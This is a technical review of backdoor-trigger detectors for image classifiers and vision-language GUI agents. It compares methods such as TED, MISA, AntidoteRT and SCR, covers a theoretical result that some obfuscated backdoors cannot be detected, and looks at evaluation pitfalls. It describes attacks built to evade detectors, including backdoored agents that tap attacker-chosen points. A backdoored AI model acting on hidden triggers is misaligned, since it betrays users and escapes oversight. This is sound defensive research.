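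The table gives invented positions for a CIFAR-10 network with 20 clean images per class. Positions can range from 1 to 181, with 181 meaning that all 180 images of the other classes are closer.

| Incoming image and its label | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean horse, "horse" | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat with all-to-one trigger, "horse" | 15 | 40 | 12 | 1 |
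| Cat with all-to-all trigger, "deer" | 14 | 38 | 30 | 1 |

Mo and colleagues use positions instead of distances because distances aren't comparable between layers of different sizes. An outlier test based on principal component analysis (PCA) learns the main ways the clean lists vary and flags a new list that departs too far from them. By default, they set the threshold so that 5% of the clean reference images fall outside it, so about 5% of clean images trigger false alarms even on a network without a backdoor. A looser threshold, four standard deviations from the mean, flagged 0.7% of clean images on a clean CIFAR-10 network and still caught 92.4% of triggered images on a backdoored one.

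This procedure doesn't require a small trigger or a single target. It works only if the image's internal activity starts out resembling that of images from another class, so a trigger that makes the network classify automobiles as trucks might be harder to detect than one that makes it classify cats as trucks.

#### Triggers that work on one class and one image

Mo and colleagues designed an attack, SSDT, to defeat earlier detectors. A second network generates a different trigger for each image. Each trigger works only on the image it was made for, and only if that image is from one source class. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 98.4% of source-class images. The table shows the share of images that each detector flagged in that test. SCAn, the detector from *Demon in the Variant*, looks for two distinct groups of features within a class, and Beatrix looks for unusual correlations between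 features.

| Detector | Triggered, source class | Triggered, other classes (harmless) | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED | 100% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Beatrix | 90.0% | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| SCAn | 36.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| SentiNet | 6.8% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| STRIP | 0% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

TED also caught every successful SSDT image on digits and traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, it caught 99% of images triggered by an ordinary source-specific patch, with 2% false alarms. It did slightly worse than Beatrix on triggers that differ from image to image but work on every class, catching 91.6% on CIFAR-10 where Beatrix caught 99.0%.

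An attacker could try to make triggered images resemble the target class inside the network. On digit images, Mo and colleagues tried three training penalties meant to do this, and TED still caught every triggered image. Mislabelling part of the training data worked better, but by the time TED's detection rate had fallen to 50%, so had the network's accuracy on clean images of the target class. Zhang, Bai and colleagues, who presented *BARBIE*, a method for inspecting whole models, in 2025, nevertheless argue that detectors based on distances between internal features, including TED, are vulnerable to adaptive attacks, though they report no test of TED against one.

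#### Working with fewer clean images

TED needs a fair number of clean images because one of them is always nearest, however far away it is. A triggered image can be far from all the clean horses and still have a horse as its nearest neighbour, which gives it position 1, the same as a real horse.

*TED++* adds a limit on distance. At each layer, it finds the clean image of the predicted class closest to the incoming image and measures how far that clean image is from its own neighbours in the class. If the incoming image is farther than this from the clean image, TED++ gives it the worst possible position. The formal definition instead bases the limit on distances among the clean images nearest to the input. With two clean images per class and the default setting, that definition would consider only one image and give a limit of zero, so the experiments probably used the first version.

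The table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10 with five clean images per class for TED and TED++.

| Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC | TED | TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.641 | 0.964 | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.994 |
| Full-image overlay | 0.739 | 0.688 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.921 |
| Warp | 0.456 | 0.725 | 0.974 | 0.965 | 0.917 |
| Source-specific patch | 0.460 | 0.600 | 0.834 | 0.686 | 1.000 |
| SSDT | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.485 | 0.925 | 0.998 |

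TED++ still worked on large triggers, although TED and IBD-PSC both did better on the overlay and the warp. Its main advantage was on source-specific attacks. On traffic signs, TED++ scored 0.917 on the source-specific patch, compared with 0.488 for IBD-PSC. On SSDT with Tiny ImageNet, all the detectors tested did worse, and TED++ scored highest at 0.792.

Reducing the clean images from 20 to 2 per class lowered TED's average AUROC over nine attacks on CIFAR-10 from 0.870 to 0.692, and TED++'s from 0.992 to 0.946. But a shortage of clean images can't fully explain TED's weak results here. With 20 per class, the number Mo and colleagues used, TED still scored only 0.743 on the source-specific patch, far below their result.

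Neither team tested an all-to-all attack, so the third row of the first table is a prediction. It is a fairly natural one, because the method doesn't check whether different images share a target.

### Copying internal features onto clean images

Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021), in *MISA*, look for unusual attributions, which are estimates of how much each pixel or internal feature contributed to the label. One way to calculate the attribution of feature *i* is

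*a*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*b* + α(*x* − *b*))/∂*x*ᵢ dα,

where *F* is the score of the predicted label, *x* is the input and *b* is a baseline such as a black image. The formula moves gradually from the baseline to the input, averages how strongly the score responds to the feature along the way, and multiplies the average by the feature's total change. Kiourti and colleagues used a related method, DeepSHAP, in their experiments.

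MISA first checks whether the pixel attributions look normal, using a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around clean examples. Kiourti and colleagues made this check very strict, so it flags about 70% of clean images. For each flagged image, MISA keeps the features whose attributions are more than two standard deviations above the mean and copies them onto 100 clean images with other labels. If the network then gives at least half of these images the incoming image's label, MISA reports a trigger. Otherwise, it repeats the procedure at the next layer.

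This resembles SentiNet's pasting test, but MISA can copy features that don't correspond to any one region of the image. That makes a large difference for triggers that cover the whole image. The next table shows averages over several datasets.

| Trigger | Triggered images flagged, pixels only | Triggered images flagged, with inner layers | Clean images flagged, with inner layers |
|---|---|---|---|
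| 3×3 patch | 93.6% | 99.4% | 12.1% |
| 8×8 patch | 74.3% | 94.0% | 13.1% |
| Patch in the centre | 68.1% | 89.1% | 13.7% |
| Full-image noise | 85.4% | 89.3% | 21.6% |
| Photo filter | 0.3% | 94.0% | 15.4% |
| Smooth full-image pattern | 0% | 98.8% | 9.3% |

So MISA doesn't depend on a small trigger, but it raises many false alarms. When it used pixels alone, it flagged at most 5.3% of clean images for any of these triggers. On CIFAR-10 networks with fixed triggers, MISA caught more triggered images than STRIP (98.6% against 87.8%), but it also wrongly flagged more clean ones (15.0% against 3.0%). MISA was also slow. It took about 0.29 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and, across the networks tested, about 91 times as long as an ordinary classification.

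Kiourti and colleagues still assume that the trigger leads to one target label whatever else the image contains. MISA's copying step depends on this, so an all-to-all trigger should defeat MISA for the same reason as SentiNet. Even if MISA isolated the trigger's features perfectly, only the clean images of the same true class, about 11 of the 100, would take the incoming image's label, and MISA needs 50. If it also copied some of the object's features, more images might take that label, but Kiourti and colleagues did not test this.

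### Learning rules from known triggered images

All these detectors learn only from clean images. *AntidoteRT* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) instead assumes that the defender has already found some triggered images, for instance by investigating strange errors during testing, and knows their true classes.

AntidoteRT records the values of the neurons in the last layer before the output. It then trains a decision tree to separate images that the network correctly labels "horse" from those that it wrongly labels "horse", and does the same for every other label. The tree produces rules such as "if neuron 12 is above 3.1 and neuron 40 is at most 0.7, the label 'horse' is wrong". Most of a backdoored network's errors on these images come from the trigger, so AntidoteRT assumes the attacker's target is the label whose error rule covers the most images. It keeps only the error rules for that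 label and flags any incoming image that satisfies one of them. Preparation took at most about 23 minutes, and checking each incoming image took about 0.07 seconds.

Usman and colleagues compared the method with STRIP and the Neural Cleanse filter, using a white square as the trigger. In a separate test, they also gave Neural Cleanse the attacker's real trigger. Each cell shows the share of triggered images flagged, then the share of clean images flagged.

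| Detector | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntidoteRT, 25% of available triggered images | 86.5% / 0.9% | 83.1% / 1.7% | 95.4% / 0.5% |
| AntidoteRT, 1% of available triggered images | 54.2% / 0.6% | 75.8% / 1.5% | 91.8% / 0.3% |
| STRIP | 54.3% / 0.2% | 89.1% / 1.7% | 0% / 0% |
| Neural Cleanse | 79.7% / 0.4% | Wrong target label | 0% / 0% |
| Neural Cleanse with the real trigger | 83.4% / 13.2% | 53.5% / 0% | 86.5% / 0% |

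On digits, 25% is 1,250 known triggered images and 1% is 50. With 50, AntidoteRT did no better than STRIP, which needs no known triggered images. On CIFAR-10, STRIP did better even when AntidoteRT had the larger set.

AntidoteRT can also repair flagged images by blacking out the pixels that a heat map links to the error rules. Neural Cleanse repairs the network instead, and STRIP has no repair step. The next table shows the share of all triggered images labelled correctly after repair, followed by accuracy on clean images.

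| Method | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntidoteRT, 25% | 85.8% / 98.6% | 62.3% / 81.9% | 93.5% / 96.3% |
| AntidoteRT, 1% | 31.0% / 98.5% | 47.8% / 82.2% | 70.6% / 96.3% |
| Neural Cleanse | 90.9% / 94.6% | Wrong target label | 3.8% / 93.7% |
| Neural Cleanse with the real trigger | 90.3% / 91.9% | 19.0% / 77.4% | 16.9% / 95.7% |

#### The sunset trigger

The rules describe neurons rather than pixels, so the trigger can be large. Usman and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with DFST, the attack that restyles the whole photograph to look like a sunset.

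| Detector | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Triggered images correct after repair | Clean accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntidoteRT | 88.3% | 2.8% | 4.6% | 80.6% |
| Neural Cleanse | 6.1% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 78.1% |
| STRIP | 0% | 1.6% | No repair step | No repair step |

Blacking out pixels cannot remove a sunset used as a trigger. A second set of rules, which predicts the true class from neuron activity, raised AntidoteRT's repair rate to about 20%.

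AntidoteRT clearly has the better detection results, but unlike STRIP and Neural Cleanse, it had already been given images with the same trigger. The test therefore shows that a sunset trigger leaves a recognisable pattern in the network's last layers, but gives little evidence about whether a defender could find that pattern without such images.

AntidoteRT chooses one target label, so in an all-to-all attack, where every label has its own error rules, it would keep the rules for one label and discard the rest. A defender could easily change the method to keep all the rules, but 50 known triggered images would then provide only about five examples for each of ten labels.

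### Removing what clean images can explain

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest detection rates of any method that reads internal features, but the method screens a training set for poisoned images and does not check individual inputs at run time.

The defender first trains a network on the suspect data. For each training image, SCR takes the features from a late layer and approximates them with a weighted average of the features of clean reference images with the same label. It subtracts the best approximation and keeps the residual. For example, if two clean horse images have the features (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), and an image labelled "horse" has (2, 2, 3), averaging the two clean images equally gives (2, 2, 0) and leaves a residual of (0, 0, 3).

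A photo of an unusual horse can also leave a large residual, so SCR looks for a direction in which many residuals from the same class are shifted together, as they would be if the images shared a trigger. It compares the size of the shift across classes using the median and the median absolute deviation, as Neural Cleanse does. In classes that stand out, it flags the images whose residuals extend far enough along the shared direction.

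With 30 clean images per class, the average rates were as follows. CIFAR-10 had twelve attacks and the other two datasets had nine.

| Training set | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.8% | 0.2% |

On CIFAR-10, SCR detected large triggers, flagging every image with a blended overlay and 99.9% of warped images. It also flagged 99.8% of images with a source-specific patch, but its false-alarm rate rose to 5.9%.

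All these attacks had one target label, and the comparison between classes depends on that. If an all-to-all attack shifted all ten classes by similar amounts, none would stand out and SCR would flag nothing. Removing the comparison would not solve the problem, because without it SCR flagged between 47% and 63% of clean images. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work.

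A defender who kept the training set could perhaps apply the final step to incoming images by checking whether their residuals point in the direction SCR found. Yang and colleagues did not test this.

### Which backdoors can a detector find in principle?

The experiments can't rule out a backdoor that leaves no usable trace inside the network. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this possibility mathematically. They define a game over a class of functions that take a string of *n* bits and output 0 or 1:

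1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different output from *f* on *x*\*, but may differ from *f* on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability ½, and must decide which.

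The defender sees the function's full description and can sample random inputs along with the function's outputs on them. A class of functions is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The game sets no limit on the trigger's size and has no target label. However, its trigger is a single random input, whereas an attacker who uses a white square chooses the pattern and can add it to any image. Christiano and colleagues need the trigger to be random because an attacker who chose it could make the backdoored function impossible to tell from the original.

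#### Unlimited computing time

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the answer depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input has VC dimension 1. Any single input can be labeled 0 or 1 by some function in the class, but no function labels two inputs 1.

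The best achievable confidence is max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε)), where *d* is the VC dimension and Θ means "up to a constant factor", so the defender can approach certainty exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/*d*.

The defender's winning strategy is to predict the output for the suspicious input from a sample of inputs and their outputs, then repeat this with fresh samples. If most predictions disagree with the function's actual output, the defender reports a trigger. The samples must be small enough to usually miss the inputs that the attacker changed. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 includes a changed input at most about a fifth of the time.

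This strategy would not depend on whether a trigger had one target or many. In an all-to-all attack on images, the equivalent would be to independently predict the label "cat" and notice that the network had output "deer".

#### Limited computing time

A practical detector has to run in polynomial time, so its running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length and of 1/δ. Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable if ε is small enough. A class is efficiently learnable if an efficient algorithm can find a good approximation to any function in the class from random examples, whatever their distribution. The defender can use that algorithm to make the predictions.

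A defender can sometimes efficiently protect a class that no efficient algorithm can learn. They construct such a class in a model of computation where every program can consult the same random function. They conjecture that a similar class exists without this shared function if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

Decision trees show how reading a function's internal structure can be faster than learning the function. When inputs are uniformly random and the tree has polynomially many leaves, the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf an input reaches. The attacker usually needs a deep leaf to change the output on the trigger without changing it on many other inputs. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about 0.1% of random inputs reach leaves 20 or more steps deep, because each such leaf receives no more than one input in 2²⁰. An input that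 reaches an unusually deep leaf is therefore suspicious, and the check takes no longer than running the tree once.

Polynomial-size Boolean circuits, a much broader class, are not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. This kind of obfuscation rewrites programs so that, if two programs have the same size and behaviour, no efficient test can tell which one a rewritten version came from. In the proof, the attacker takes a function whose outputs look random, flips its output on the trigger alone, and obfuscates the result. No polynomial-time detector can then do noticeably better than guessing, even when given the full circuit.

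Large neural networks can compute such circuits, so under these assumptions no efficient detector can catch every backdoor that an attacker can build into a network's weights. The proof does not cover an attacker who only poisons training images, because ordinary training is very unlikely to produce an obfuscated circuit. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a defender can efficiently protect shallow circuits, whose depth grows logarithmically with input length.

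## Why do published comparisons disagree, and what would a detector do in service?

Newer detectors are often compared with STRIP, the blending test from 2019, so several teams have measured how well it detects a small patch trigger on CIFAR-10. Although this is an easy task, their results range from perfect to useless.

| Study | Network | STRIP's result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2019 | 8 convolutional layers | Missed none of 2,000 triggered images at 0.5% false positives |
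| Li and colleagues, 2021 | ResNet-18 | Caught 0.9% in one attack and 0.1% in another, at about 6% false positives |
| Usman and colleagues, 2022 | 4 convolutional layers | Caught 89.1% at 1.7% false positives |
| Guo and colleagues, 2023 | ResNet | AUROC of 0.989 |

Other studies report results in between. Dong and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.933 for STRIP on CIFAR-10, and TED++ reports 0.641 for STRIP on a patch trigger.

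### Looking for the cause

Network design can't be the whole explanation for STRIP's failure, though Li and colleagues blame it in part. Guo and colleagues also ran STRIP's official code on ResNets, and it separated patched images from clean ones almost perfectly. Gao and colleagues got perfect separation on traffic signs with a 20-layer ResNet. They also found that a deeper network helped. For a large trigger on CIFAR-10, STRIP missed 0.9% of triggered images with two convolutional layers and none with eight, at a false positive rate of 0.5% in both cases.

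The threshold doesn't explain the gap either. Gao and colleagues set theirs using only clean images, while Li and colleagues searched for the best threshold, which gave STRIP an advantage.

The choice of clean images could matter more. Li and colleagues counted false alarms only on real trucks, the target class, while the other teams used clean images of all classes. If a network is unusually confident about trucks, even in blends, the threshold must be very low to let most real trucks pass, and more triggered images get through. But counting only target-class images would have made no difference in Gao and colleagues' test. A random sample of 2,000 clean images contains about 200 from the target class, and every clean image scored millions of times higher than the highest-scoring triggered one.

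The networks also differed in how often they had seen the trigger during training. Li and colleagues poisoned about 2% of the training images and Guo and colleagues poisoned 5% to 10%, so Guo and colleagues' networks may have learned to recognise the patch under worse conditions. But on unblended images, Li and colleagues' trigger worked about as often as Usman and colleagues' (94% to 95%), and STRIP caught most of Usman and colleagues' triggered images.

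The blending weight is the most likely cause. Li and colleagues used a weight of 0.5, so a white pixel (255) blended with a pixel of 100 becomes a light grey of about 178. Gao and colleagues used a standard function that takes a separate weight for each picture, and the two weights don't have to add up to 1. They name the function but don't report the weights. If both were 1, the same two pixels would add up to 355, which would be capped at 255, and the square would stay pure white in every blend.

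STRIP's detection rates also suggest that blending weakened the trigger. STRIP caught only 0.1% of triggered images in one of Li and colleagues' attacks, far less than random flagging would. The network must have been less certain about blends of triggered images than about blends of trucks. A weakened trigger could cause this. If a blend looks 50% cat and 50% dog, its entropy is 1 bit. If the trigger moves a third of the probability to "truck", each class has a third and the entropy rises to 1.58 bits, so the image looks cleaner by STRIP's measure. Rerunning STRIP on the same networks with several blending weights would test this explanation.

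#### Two oddities in the 2022 results

Usman and colleagues' figure of 89.1% is a share of all triggered images, including the 5.6% on which the trigger failed. If STRIP missed all of those, it caught about 94% of the attacks that succeeded, which is closer to the 2019 result.

On traffic signs, STRIP flagged no images in their tests, clean or triggered, although Gao and colleagues had found perfect separation on the same dataset. A negative threshold would explain this. At a false positive rate of 1%, the usual threshold falls below zero whenever the standard deviation of the clean scores is more than 43% of their mean. The standard deviation was 36% of the mean in Gao and colleagues' traffic-sign test, and it could easily exceed 43% with a somewhat different network.

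### What a survey of 183 papers found

Abad and colleagues examined how researchers test backdoor defences in general. Almost all of the 183 papers they reviewed come from nine leading conferences on AI and security. They added STRIP, which was published elsewhere, because it was the second most common defence that other papers used for comparison.

Most papers use three datasets, one to three types of model and one to five attacks. CIFAR-10 is by far the most common dataset. The survey's introduction says that 73% of defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or handwritten digits, while its conclusion says that they were tested *only* on those two datasets. About 20% of papers use ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The five most common attacks all date from 2021 or earlier.

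The survey also counted what papers leave out:

| Information | Papers that provide it |
|---|---|
| Source code | About 80% |
| Running time | About 5% |
| A measure of how stealthy the attack is | 9 of 183 |
| Attack success rate | About 65% at AI conferences, 80% at security conferences |
| Accuracy on clean images | About 48% at AI conferences, 39% at security conferences |

The last two rows are a problem for anyone choosing a defence. A defence can bring attack success close to zero by ruining the classifier, and a reader can't tell whether this happened unless the paper reports clean accuracy. Most papers also don't discuss what the defence does to a model that has no backdoor. An attacker who knows which detector a defender uses can train the model against the signal the detector relies on, yet only about 58% of the papers cover such an attacker.

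Abad and colleagues then ran 15 defences on three datasets, four network designs and five attacks. The more than 3,000 experiments took over 170 days of computing time. Defences that worked on handwritten digits often failed on ImageNet-1K, either leaving the attack in place or destroying the model's accuracy. The researchers used each defence's default settings, which they say probably understates how well several of them work.

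They also found that repeating an experiment could change the result. They ran one setting ten times, using a patch trigger and an 18-layer ResNet, with 0.5% of the CIFAR-100 training data poisoned. Clean accuracy barely changed between runs for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them. Li and colleagues trained only one network per attack, so some of the disagreement over STRIP may be due to chance, though chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between a perfect score and 0.1%.

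STRIP was not among the 15 defences, but SCALE-UP was. The table shows its averages on CIFAR-100 across attacks and network designs.

| Share of training data poisoned | Attack success with SCALE-UP | Clean accuracy with SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 48.6% | 62.2% |
| 1% | 62.4% | 63.2% |
| 5% | 78.0% | 61.2% |
| 20% | 84.3% | 55.5% |

This attack success is hard to compare with the average AUROC of over 0.9 that Guo and colleagues reported on other datasets, although it looks much worse. Abad and colleagues attribute the high attack success to the backdoor staying active on images the filter doesn't remove. If they calculated attack success only on those images, it could be high even if SCALE-UP caught most of the triggered images.

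They recommend a public list of baseline results that every new paper would have to report. An earlier project, BackdoorBench, compares only 12 defences under common conditions.

### From a balanced test to live traffic

Half of the images carried a trigger in the tests by Gao and colleagues and by Usman and colleagues. Li and colleagues' multi-class test had about nine triggered images for every clean one. Triggered images would presumably be rare in service.

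AUROC doesn't reflect this difference. It compares images in pairs, so it has the same value whether half of all images carry a trigger or one in a million does. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but an operator can't use it alone to work out how many alarms will be false. It also doesn't determine the detection rate at a useful threshold. STRIP's AUROC was 0.989 in Guo and colleagues' test, and a detector with that score might catch nothing until it flags 1.1% of clean images.

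The share of flags that are correct depends on three numbers: the share *p* of images that carry a trigger, the true positive rate *T* and the false positive rate *F*. It is

*pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

With *T* at 95% and *F* at 5%, 95% of flags are correct if half of the images carry a trigger. If only one image in 10,000 does, a million images include 100 triggered ones, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 clean images, or 49,995. Only 95 of the 50,090 flags are then correct, or about 0.2%. At ten seconds per flag, a person would need 139 hours to check them all.

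Lowering the false positive rate helps a great deal, as the next table shows for the same million images. The table holds the detection rate at 95%, although in practice a stricter threshold also lowers it.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Correct share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 48.7% |

The rate of one in 10,000 is only an assumption, and an attacker might send a single triggered image or thousands. If the model has no backdoor, every flag is a false alarm.

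The published tests are too small to establish the rates in the lower rows. STRIP flagged none of 2,000 clean images in its best tests, but its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.15% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, it would raise about 1,500 false alarms per million images, and only about 6% of its flags would be correct even if it caught all 100 triggered images.

Knowing the target label makes a flag more likely to be correct. Li and colleagues' feature comparison flagged none of 900 real trucks, so its false positive rate on trucks could be as high as 0.33%. But it checks only images that the network labels "truck", about a tenth of clean traffic, so at that rate it would raise about 330 false alarms per million images. If it caught every triggered image, about 23% of its flags would be correct. An all-to-all attack removes this advantage because every label is a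 target.

### Detectors held to 1% false alarms

*IDEA*, the November 2026 study of GUI agents mentioned earlier, sets the false positive rate in advance and measures how many attacks each detector catches. The agents look at a screenshot, read an instruction such as "open the settings", and decide where to tap or what to type. The experiments used five copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that processes images and text. Each copy was backdoored with its own attack, with 10% of the training steps poisoned.

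The researchers tested their adapted versions of STRIP and SCALE-UP on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered steps for each attack.

| Trigger | What the agent does | Triggered steps flagged | Clean steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon in the bottom right corner | Taps a fixed point | 93.7% | 1.1% |
| Pop-up banner | Taps the banner | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| The same corner icon | Types the attacker's text | 0% | 0.5% |
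| Icon in a random place | Taps the icon | 16.9% | 0.4% |
| Faint icon pattern over the whole screen | Taps the attacker's chosen point | 5.8% | 0.9% |

The first and third attacks use the same icon, yet STRIP detected nearly all triggered steps in one and none in the other. So detection depends on what the model has learned to do with a trigger as well as on how the trigger looks. In the fourth attack, the tap the attacker wants changes with every screen, a little like the wrong label in an all-to-all attack.

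SCALE-UP raised no alarm on any step because its scores are coarse, as described earlier, and too many clean steps tied at the highest score. In a separate run, the researchers added tiny random numbers to the clean scores to break such ties. SCALE-UP then caught at most 0.9% of triggered steps, about the same as its false alarm rate, so the ties were not its only problem.

Two other image detectors also did badly in the study's main comparison. TeCo caught at most 0.6% of successful attacks in any of the five models, and IBD-PSC at most 2.6%. TeCo's 0.6% was for the faint pattern, despite an AUROC of 0.882. Similarly, a vision-language model used as a judge caught only 48.1% of triggered steps on the pop-up banner, despite an AUROC of 0.976.

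These agents output screen positions and text instead of one of ten classes, so the results may partly reflect how the researchers adapted each detector. The results are better evidence of how a detector works when moved to a new kind of model than of how it performs on CIFAR-10.

#### The study's own detector

The study's proposed detector changes the instruction or blurs parts of the screen, and measures how far the model's internal state moves each time. On an ordinary step, a new instruction should move the state a long way, and blurring one region should move it less. The detector flags a step if either response is unusual. At a target of 1% false alarms, it caught at least 89.8% of successful attacks in each of the five models.

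Lowering the target false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.5% reduced the detector's detection rate for the faint pattern from 89.8% to 56.9%. A defender who needs very few false alarms may therefore catch far fewer triggered images than a paper reports at 1%.

All the false alarms came from the roughly 5% of clean steps whose internal state was already unusual, and the detector flagged about one in seven of those. If an image detector behaved the same way, it would reject far more than 1% of the pictures from a user whose pictures were clean but unusual. The 1% target also holds only on average and for traffic that resembles the clean examples. Across 20 random divisions of the data, the highest false positive rate was 2.3%.

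The study's way of setting thresholds also requires at least 99 clean examples for a false-alarm target of 1%, and at least 9,999 for a target of 0.01%, the last row of the earlier table of false alarms. Many published image detectors use a few hundred clean images or fewer.

### Access, clean data and time

The detectors also differ in what a defender needs to run them. The figures below come from each method's own tests or follow from its procedure.

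| Method | Access to the model | Clean images | Preparation | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP (blending) | Class probabilities | Some to blend, some to set the threshold | Set the threshold | 10 to 100 classifications |
| SCALE-UP (brightening) | Labels | None, or 100 per class | None, or score the clean images | 5 classifications |
| TeCo (corruption) | Labels | None, though ten help | None | Up to 75 classifications |
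| SentiNet (copying regions) | Inner layers | 100, plus some to set the threshold | Set the threshold | 2.5 to 5 seconds |
| Five metrics (exchanging centres) | Labels | 130 | Train six outlier detectors | 1,440 classifications |
| TRIM (removing regions) | Labels | None | None | About 7 seconds |
| Trigger inversion with feature comparison | Weights | 100 per class | Search for the trigger | One comparison of features, for target-label images only |
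| IBD-PSC (amplifying the network) | Weights | About 100 | Choose the layers | 5 classifications |
| TED (following neighbours) | Inner layers | 20 per class | Record the clean images' activations | One comparison per layer |
| AntidoteRT (learned rules) | Last inner layer | Thousands, plus known triggered images | Up to 23 minutes | 0.07 seconds |

A detector described as "black-box" may still need more than the model's outputs. Gao and colleagues use the term for both SentiNet and Neural Cleanse in their comparison with STRIP. Neither method works from the outputs alone, so a company that rents a classifier over the internet could not use either one.

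The times come from different computers, so the number of classifications is a better guide than seconds. Even so, the effect of extra classifications depends on who runs the model. Guo and colleagues found that SCALE-UP added only about 5% to the time per image, because a graphics card can classify all the copies at once. But a customer who pays for each query would pay for six classifications instead of one.

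STRIP took 6.1 milliseconds per image with ten blends, so checking a million images would take 1.7 hours on one graphics card. SentiNet would take 29 days at 2.5 seconds per image, and TRIM would take 81 days at 7 seconds. Trigger inversion takes much less time because the search runs only once. Neural Cleanse took 15 minutes in one CIFAR-10 test, which is 0.9 milliseconds per image when spread over a million images.

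A defender can also combine a quick test with a slow one. *IDEA* runs a quick check on every step, which adds 0.034 seconds to the 0.65 seconds the agent already takes. The full test adds 0.79 seconds but runs on only about 3% of clean steps. The average delay on clean steps is therefore about 0.06 seconds, or 9% of the agent's usual time. TeCo, which has no quick first stage, needed 13 to 15 seconds per step.

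The same arrangement could make a slow image detector practical. If STRIP flagged 1% of clean images and TRIM examined only those, TRIM's average running time would fall from 7 seconds to 0.07 seconds per clean image. TRIM could also clear many of STRIP's false alarms, unless both tests wrongly flag the same unusual images. But TRIM would never run on the triggered images that STRIP had missed, such as those with a warp or an all-to-all trigger.
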